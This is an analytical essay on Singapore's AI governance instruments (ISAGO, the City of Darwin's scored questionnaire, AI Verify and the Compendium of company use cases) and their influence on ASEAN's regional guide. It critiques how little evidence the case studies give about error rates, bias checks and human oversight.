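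There is still a good case for this flexibility if the aim is to help an organisation find its own gaps. A small shop whose chatbot gives opening hours would waste money by hiring an independent team to reproduce the model. A score would need weights, and it's hard to decide how much an appeals procedure should count compared with accurate data. A pass mark would also give staff a reason to hide problems. In January 2020 there were also few standards to certify against. ISAGO's annex lists two dozen relevant standards that two international bodies were still developing.

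An organisation could skip any question that does not apply, explain why, and attach a document as evidence for each "yes" answer. This would make the answers much easier to check without requiring every organisation to do the same things.

### Darwin's pilot and its scored questionnaire

AI Singapore, a national research programme, drew on ISAGO for an internal checklist, and the City of Darwin in northern Australia piloted it. The PDPC's *Compendium of Use Cases* describes how Darwin installed 138 new security cameras in its city centre as part of a A$10 million project. Software counts pedestrians, measures their speed, and records the type, colour and speed of vehicles. The analytics tool has no facial recognition and produces anonymised data for city planning. Only law enforcement agencies can access footage that identifies people.

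Darwin describes its approach as human-in-the-loop because staff review the reports and the system makes no decisions. The city also hired an independent privacy consultant and held public information sessions about the cameras.

These safeguards seem sensible, but the case study provides little evidence about ISAGO. It concludes that using the guide "ensured" that the city followed strict standards, protected privacy and maintained public trust. Yet it doesn't include any of the city's answers, any gap that staff found or any change they made because of it. The privacy assessment took place in December 2019, the month before ISAGO came out. The case study also reports that commercial break-ins fell by 38% in the year to July 2020, but that year included the start of the pandemic, and the case study doesn't compare the results with areas that had no new cameras.

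The City of Darwin then built an online questionnaire, the AI Quick Start Guide. According to the city's *Artificial Intelligence Checklist*, its partners were the PDPC and the Australian Computer Society. The questionnaire has 16 questions about the organisation and 22 about its data and model (Beck, *Darwin's AI Quick Start Guide*, 2021). A score from 0 to 100% then places the organisation in one of four bands: Aspiring (up to 30%), Emerging (31–60%), Confident (61–85%) or Leader (86% and above).

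According to Govlaunch's *Darwin launches interactive guide to jumpstart AI use*, most questions are yes-or-no or multiple choice, and the questionnaire takes less than ten minutes. Anyone who answers "no/unsure" gets advice. Govlaunch's example repeats ISAGO's wording and comes from the question about representative data, which ISAGO labels as relevant only in limited scenarios.

The score gives managers a quick idea of where they are weak. But ten minutes for 38 questions allows about 16 seconds each, which is not enough to look anything up, so an organisation could be rated a Leader by guessing confidently. The total can also hide a serious failure. If all the questions counted equally, an organisation could get five wrong and still score 87%, even if one of the five was about whether it had assessed the impact on people.

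### What AI Verify added

Josephine Teo launched AI Verify at Davos on 25 May 2022. "Voluntary self-assessment is a start", according to *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, an article on the OECD's AI website, but companies also need to support their claims in a way others can verify. AI Verify therefore combines a process checklist with software that tests the model.

Each item on the checklist has a desired outcome, a process for achieving it and the evidence that would support a yes. The company answers yes, no or not applicable, and can add an explanation. For human involvement, for example, the insurer would need a document that defines the person's role. To detect changes in its data, it would record the distribution of its inputs and could compare earlier and current inputs using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative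 distributions. If 40% of earlier applicants were under 35 and 55% of current applicants are, the gap at that age is 15 percentage points. The checklist does not specify how large a gap should concern the insurer.

The software tests explainability by estimating how much each factor contributed to the model's output, robustness by checking whether the model can handle unexpected input, and fairness by comparing the model's output with the true outcomes across groups. The company chooses which characteristics define those groups, so an insurer that grouped people only by gender would learn nothing about racial bias.

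According to MDDI's *Background on Singapore's AI Governance Work*, the first version of the software could only handle models of up to about two gigabytes and could not run robustness tests on models that predict a quantity. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* states that the software now works with common prediction models on most image and tabular data. That would include the insurer's model.

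AI Verify makes a company's claims easier to check, but it doesn't define what is acceptable. Companies choose their own benchmarks and can run the tests themselves. The government does not guarantee that a tested system is safe or free from bias, so the insurer could publish an accurate report on a model that many applicants would consider unfair.

ISAGO remains in use alongside the newer tools. A flow chart, the AI Verify Foundation's *Where is your organisation on your responsible AI journey?*, directs organisations without a governance framework to the Model Framework and the Compendium. Those that already have one can use ISAGO to assess their practices and AI Verify's checklist to assess how they manage their models. AI Verify's software then tests the models, and a separate tool, Project Moonshot, evaluates applications built on large language models. Our insurer would start with ISAGO,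 then use the checklist and run the tests. It could share the resulting report with customers or a regulator.

Companies can now arrange an outside check more easily, though it is still voluntary. In October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation accredited its first five testing firms, including PwC Singapore and Resaro, according to Chee's *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (2026). The IMDA announced them along with a starter kit for checking whether AI agents stay within their permissions. Resaro is also a premier member of the foundation, according to the foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Accreditation lasts a year and covers only technical testing, not audits of a company's governance. An accredited firm could test whether the insurer's model is biased against women, but its accreditation does not cover judging whether the insurer handles appeals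 properly.

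## What the company use cases report and what they can show

The Compendium describes 16 organisations, eight in each volume. The first volume, which the PDPC published alongside the second edition of the Framework, has cases from banking, payments, education, healthcare, pharmaceuticals and online security. The second volume, from October 2020, covers the City of Darwin, Google, Microsoft, the Singaporean software company TAIGER, and four companies that built models with AI Singapore.

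Most of the case studies introduce the organisation and its AI system, then go through the four areas of the Model Framework in order. They usually end with benefits, such as saved time or greater trust.

### How much people are involved

| Level of human involvement | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | HSBC (loans), MSD (employees likely to leave), Omada Health (health coaching), RenalTeam (dialysis), City of Darwin (street cameras) |
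| Human-over-the-loop | DBS (money laundering), Ngee Ann Polytechnic (admissions), Visa (travel offers), Sompo (insurance claims) |
| In-the-loop at first, then over-the-loop | IBM (product defects), TAIGER (extracting data from documents) |
| Depends on the client or the use | Callsign (identity checks), Google (celebrity recognition), Microsoft (chatbots) |
| Not stated | UCARE.AI (hospital bills), VersaFleet (delivery routes) |

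None of the organisations reports choosing human-out-of-the-loop, but some systems labelled human-over-the-loop make decisions that no person sees. The labels aren't always consistent. Visa predicts which cards people will use for travel and sends the scores to banks, which decide who gets an offer. Visa calls this human-over-the-loop, although its AI only makes a recommendation.

Some of the reasons for choosing a level of human involvement are commercial. Callsign suggests that a bank might involve people less in checks on corporate customers, because interrupting their transactions could have serious consequences. It also cites the cost of customer support as a reason to involve people less.

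Only the DBS case study mentions the probability-severity matrix, and it doesn't place the system in a cell. The Compendium therefore doesn't show which level of human involvement an organisation should choose when a mistake could be severe.

### DBS and the alerts that nobody reviews

DBS already had a non-AI system that raised alerts about possible money laundering, but many of the alerts were false and took staff time to review. The bank built a model to filter them. Nobody reviews the alerts that the model classifies as false with high confidence. Staff review the rest, in detail if the risk rating is high.

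DBS trained the model on about 8,000 alerts from one year and back-tested it on about 4,500 alerts from six months. It then ran the model in parallel with the existing system for four months, on about 4,600 more alerts. Development and testing took almost two years. A committee on financial crime models reviewed the model before the head of legal and compliance approved it. The bank tracks the model's performance every month, and the machine learning team reviews it every six months.

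This is careful work, but the numbers measure how much DBS tested, not how well the filter performed. The case study gives no error rate. The most important figure would be the number of truly suspicious alerts that the filter dismissed. Suppose 100 of the 4,600 alerts in the parallel run involved real money laundering. A filter that dismissed every alert would be right about 98% of the time but miss all 100 cases.

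DBS could presumably work out the rate of missed cases from the parallel run. It withholds detailed information about the model because criminals could use it to avoid detection. That is a good reason to hide the warning signs the model uses, but a weaker reason to hide the overall rate of missed cases. DBS uses a dashboard to explain the model's results to the Monetary Authority of Singapore, so the regulator can judge the filter better than a company reading the Compendium can.

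### Ngee Ann Polytechnic and the second look at rejections

Ngee Ann Polytechnic admits some students for their aptitude and interests before they have their final grades. Three of its schools receive over 4,000 of these applications a year, each with two short write-ups, and staff used to spend 470 hours reviewing them. In July 2019 the polytechnic piloted EVA, a system that reads the write-ups in two hours and selects applicants for interview. EVA also chats with applicants online, and staff use the answers to prepare interview questions.

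Lecturers then reread the write-ups of everyone EVA rejected and invite those who meet the criteria. Because of this second review, the polytechnic saved only 135 of the 470 hours, or 29%.

The extra work makes sense because the lecturers are the only safeguard if EVA rejects a strong applicant, whereas interviewers can still notice a weak one it selects. At DBS, no one reviews the alerts that the filter confidently dismisses, even though a mistake there would let a criminal through. DBS has far more reason to save staff time, but staff could still check a random sample of the dismissed alerts. The DBS case study doesn't mention such a check.

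EVA's accuracy is 76%. Its developers studied how staff had shortlisted past applicants, so the figure probably means that EVA's results match earlier staff decisions about three-quarters of the time. If so, a model that reproduced the staff's biases could still have high accuracy. The polytechnic left out names and email addresses, but applicants' accounts of their hobbies or schools may still reveal their gender or background.

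The polytechnic trained EVA on write-ups by students taking O-levels, Singapore's main secondary school exams, and validated it on write-ups by students from a vocational institute. The polytechnic says that using both groups minimised selection bias, but it trained EVA only on the first group, and the case study doesn't report accuracy separately for the second.

The polytechnic also reports that 92% of applicants were satisfied with EVA, but it asked them at the end of the online chat, presumably before they knew whether they had an interview. The case study omits a more useful figure, the number of rejected applicants whom lecturers reinstated. If they reinstated very few, either EVA rarely rejects good applicants or lecturers tend to agree with it.

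### HSBC and the loan officers' decision

HSBC uses a neural network to sort loan applicants into risk tiers. Staff consider the score along with the applicant's credit history, debt relative to income and other factors, then decide whether to lend. If a customer appeals, the bank reviews how the model produced the score.

A global committee chaired by the Chief Risk Officer oversees HSBC's models. A team independent of the developers validates each model before the bank uses it. An executive approved the loan model only after making sure the developers had dealt with the issues this team raised. Developers also fill in a standard template so that someone else can assess their work. Another lender could usefully copy this separation of roles, since developers may overlook faults in their own models.

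The bias checks are less convincing. HSBC uses k-fold validation, among other methods, "to rule out any bias in the results". In k-fold validation, developers divide the data into several parts, train the model on all but one, test it on the remaining part and repeat for every part. This shows how well the model predicts cases it hasn't seen, but it can't rule out discrimination, because a model that consistently underrates women would do so in every part. HSBC would need to compare results between groups, as the recruitment company pymetrics does with the four-fifths rule.

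The case study also doesn't report how often staff disagree with the score. If they nearly always follow it, the human-in-the-loop approach gives applicants little extra protection. When the PDPC published the case study, HSBC was still only planning to tell customers when it used AI, so its practice fell short of the Model Framework's advice on disclosure.

### AI Singapore's projects

Through its 100 Experiments programme, AI Singapore builds models for companies that can't find a suitable product on the market. Each company supplies half the resources, and development takes 9 to 18 months. By October 2020 the programme had started over 50 projects.

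Each proposal goes through four stages of review, according to the PDPC. Staff first check whether AI would be worth more than a simpler solution, then whether the data is good enough. Engineers and the company next write a technical proposal, which must meet AI Singapore's ethics protocols. A committee of engineering heads reviews the project, and the management committee then votes on it. Checking for a simpler solution first is sensible because a company that doesn't need AI can avoid its risks.

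RenalTeam, which runs dialysis centres, wanted to predict which patients would need hospital treatment. For one month its nurses assessed patients as usual and recorded their predictions. AI Singapore then ran the model on the same patients' data and compared both sets of predictions with who had gone to hospital. The model's precision, meaning the share of patients flagged as high-risk who did go to hospital, was 36% better than the nurses'.

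This is the best test in the Compendium, because it compares the model with nurses doing the same task and checks both against what happened. But the result is hard to interpret, because the case study doesn't specify whether the 36% improvement in precision, the share of flagged patients who went to hospital, is relative or in percentage points. If the nurses' precision was 50%, the model's would be 68% on the first reading and 86% on the second. The case study also omits the number of patients and the recall of each method, which is the share of hospitalised patients it flagged. Recall matters because a model can achieve high precision by flagging only the most obvious cases and missing the rest.

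The comparison may also have been unfair to the nurses, because part of their job was to advise patients to seek medical attention. If a nurse's warning led to early treatment that kept a patient out of hospital, the nurse's correct prediction would count as a mistake. The test also compared the model with nurses, whereas RenalTeam planned for nurses to use the model as a second opinion. A trial of nurses with and without the model would have been more relevant.

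The insurer Sompo uses its model to sort personal accident claims. It pays low-risk claims immediately and sends high-risk ones to investigators, so 10 to 20% of customers now receive their money within minutes. Reviewing the model's errors helped the team find claims that people had labelled wrongly, and the resulting changes raised the model's accuracy in detecting fraud by 12%. The model processes every claim, which Sompo reports as "100% fraud detection coverage", but staff had already been reviewing every claim by hand. The figure doesn't measure how many frauds the model catches.

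IBM's model predicts which batches of hardware are likely to be defective. It reached 85% on its main performance measure, against a target of 80%, and cut engineers' checks from an average of 30 minutes to a few minutes. Engineers originally reviewed every prediction but now review only batches flagged as high-risk. IBM says it would rather investigate a good batch than release a defective one, but its engineers no longer check the unflagged batches, where the model may have missed a defect.

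### Google's limits on its own tool

Google's tool finds celebrities in films, television and sports broadcasts by comparing faces with a gallery of thousands of famous people. The obvious danger is that someone could use it for surveillance. Google leaves the level of human involvement to customers, but restricts what they can do with the tool:

- The gallery covers people such as actors and athletes who make their living mainly by choosing to appear on screen. They can ask Google to leave them out.
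- Customers can't add anyone to the gallery, even for private use.
- Google manually reviews each customer, which must be an established media company or one of its partners, and allows only professionally produced video.

These limits are more reliable than asking customers to supervise the tool responsibly, because a customer who ignores that request still can't search for a neighbour who isn't in the gallery. Google adopted the limits on the recommendation of Business for Social Responsibility, a non-profit that advised on human rights.

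Google also found that error rates differed by skin tone, partly because its test data had inaccurate skin tone labels. It changed how it categorised skin tone and added manual labelling, which improved the results. The case study doesn't give the error rates before or after. Still, admitting a fault and explaining the repair helps other companies more than a general claim of fairness. Microsoft is similarly frank about Tay, a chatbot it took offline soon after launch because users had taught it to behave badly.

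### What the cases can prove

The PDPC describes the organisations as having "either implemented or aligned" their practices with the Model Framework, and an organisation's practices can align with guidance it never used. HSBC based its model risk framework on guidance from US banking regulators, Microsoft announced its AI principles in 2016, and Google released its own in 2018. The first volume of use cases came out on the same day as the second edition, so the only published version those organisations could have followed was the first edition.

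The cases are also a favourable selection. Organisations came forward to share their practices, and none of the cases describes a company that tried the Model Framework and found it useless. The PDPC doesn't report an audit of the cases, and it disclaims responsibility for errors. At least one got through: a footnote wrongly describes BERT, the language model behind EVA, as a combination of recurrent and convolutional neural networks. (The T stands for "Transformers", a different design.)

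AI Singapore's section is similarly optimistic, claiming that all four models exceeded the companies' expectations and that the companies eventually adapted or deployed them. But VersaFleet's case study says only that the company "might potentially incorporate aspects" of its prototype.

Even accurate performance figures wouldn't measure the effect of governance. UCARE.AI's system predicts hospital bills with 82% accuracy, but it might have done just as well without the Model Framework. To find out, researchers could compare similar projects with and without the recommended measures, or count the problems that each measure caught. TAIGER comes closest to claiming a direct benefit, though a commercial one. It says responsible practices helped it win some projects from competitors, but it doesn't name the projects.

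The Compendium is much better as a set of worked examples. A lender can see how HSBC separates developers from reviewers, and a college can copy Ngee Ann's second review of rejections. Readers should still compare the examples with the guidance. MSD, for instance, excluded gender and ethnicity from its model for predicting which employees might leave, although the Model Framework warns against removing such attributes too early.

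### Evidence of wider adoption

In his foreword to the Model Framework, Iswaran wrote that he was "heartened by the diversity of organisations" that had adopted its practices, but the PDPC gave no figures. *U4SSC Case study Singapore*, from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, describes the Compendium as a way to inspire local organisations but gives no number for how many it inspired.

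AI Singapore provides a more concrete number. It had started over 50 projects, and its ethics protocols closely follow the Model Framework. However, its 100 Experiments programme began in October 2017, over a year before the first edition, so some projects may have started without the Framework's guidance. A national programme is also more likely than a private company to follow the government's advice. A survey of randomly chosen companies that use AI would be better evidence, especially if it asked what they had changed because of the Model Framework.

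### What the ASEAN guide took over

The clearest evidence of the framework's influence is a voluntary regional guide for organisations that use AI. The digital ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), then a group of ten countries, endorsed it in February 2024, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. A law firm's comparison, Linklaters' *Association of Southeast Asian Nations provides guidance on AI governance and ethics*, found the guide in line with Singapore's second edition.

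ASEAN (2024) reused much of the Model Framework's text. The guide has the same four areas, with almost identical descriptions, and the same matrix and three levels of human involvement. It repeats the example of a refused borrower who would have been approved if their average debt had been 15% lower. Its risk assessment template is adapted from ISAGO, and it refers readers to both volumes of the Compendium. It also proposes a similar compendium for the region.

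Three of the guide's six use cases come from Singapore, including one from UCARE.AI. Its case study describes continual improvement but reports 82% accuracy, the same figure as in January 2020. In 2019, the Non-Profit Working Group on AI criticised the suggestion that machine predictions spare patients from human bias, but the guide repeats that suggestion.

ASEAN fixed several weaknesses. It replaced the satnav example of human-over-the-loop with a self-driving car whose driver must be ready to take over. It warns that people may approve an AI's recommendations out of habit, and it advises organisations on off-the-shelf AI, which the Model Framework excludes. The template covers whether an organisation has assessed costs and benefits, not merely whether it has considered doing so. However, it has only 39 questions, compared with ISAGO's 64, and omits the one about whether customers can ask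 for a review of important decisions, though the main text still recommends offering such reviews.

The guide also gives the advice on severe harms that the Model Framework lacks. It generally recommends human-in-the-loop when harm is both severe and likely. Its three risk tiers are more confusing. Minimal risk means low severity and low probability, while high risk means "high severity of harm and/or high probability of harm". These definitions cover all four cells of the matrix, leaving none for medium risk. They also class frequent but trivial mistakes as high-risk, so a shop whose food recommendations were often poor would need strict human control. Yet the guide uses product recommendations as its example of human-out-of-the-loop.

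ASEAN (2025) added a supplement on generative AI. Its nine policy recommendations are generally similar to those in Singapore's 2024 generative AI framework, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*. One of the supplement's four use cases comes from the AI Verify Foundation.
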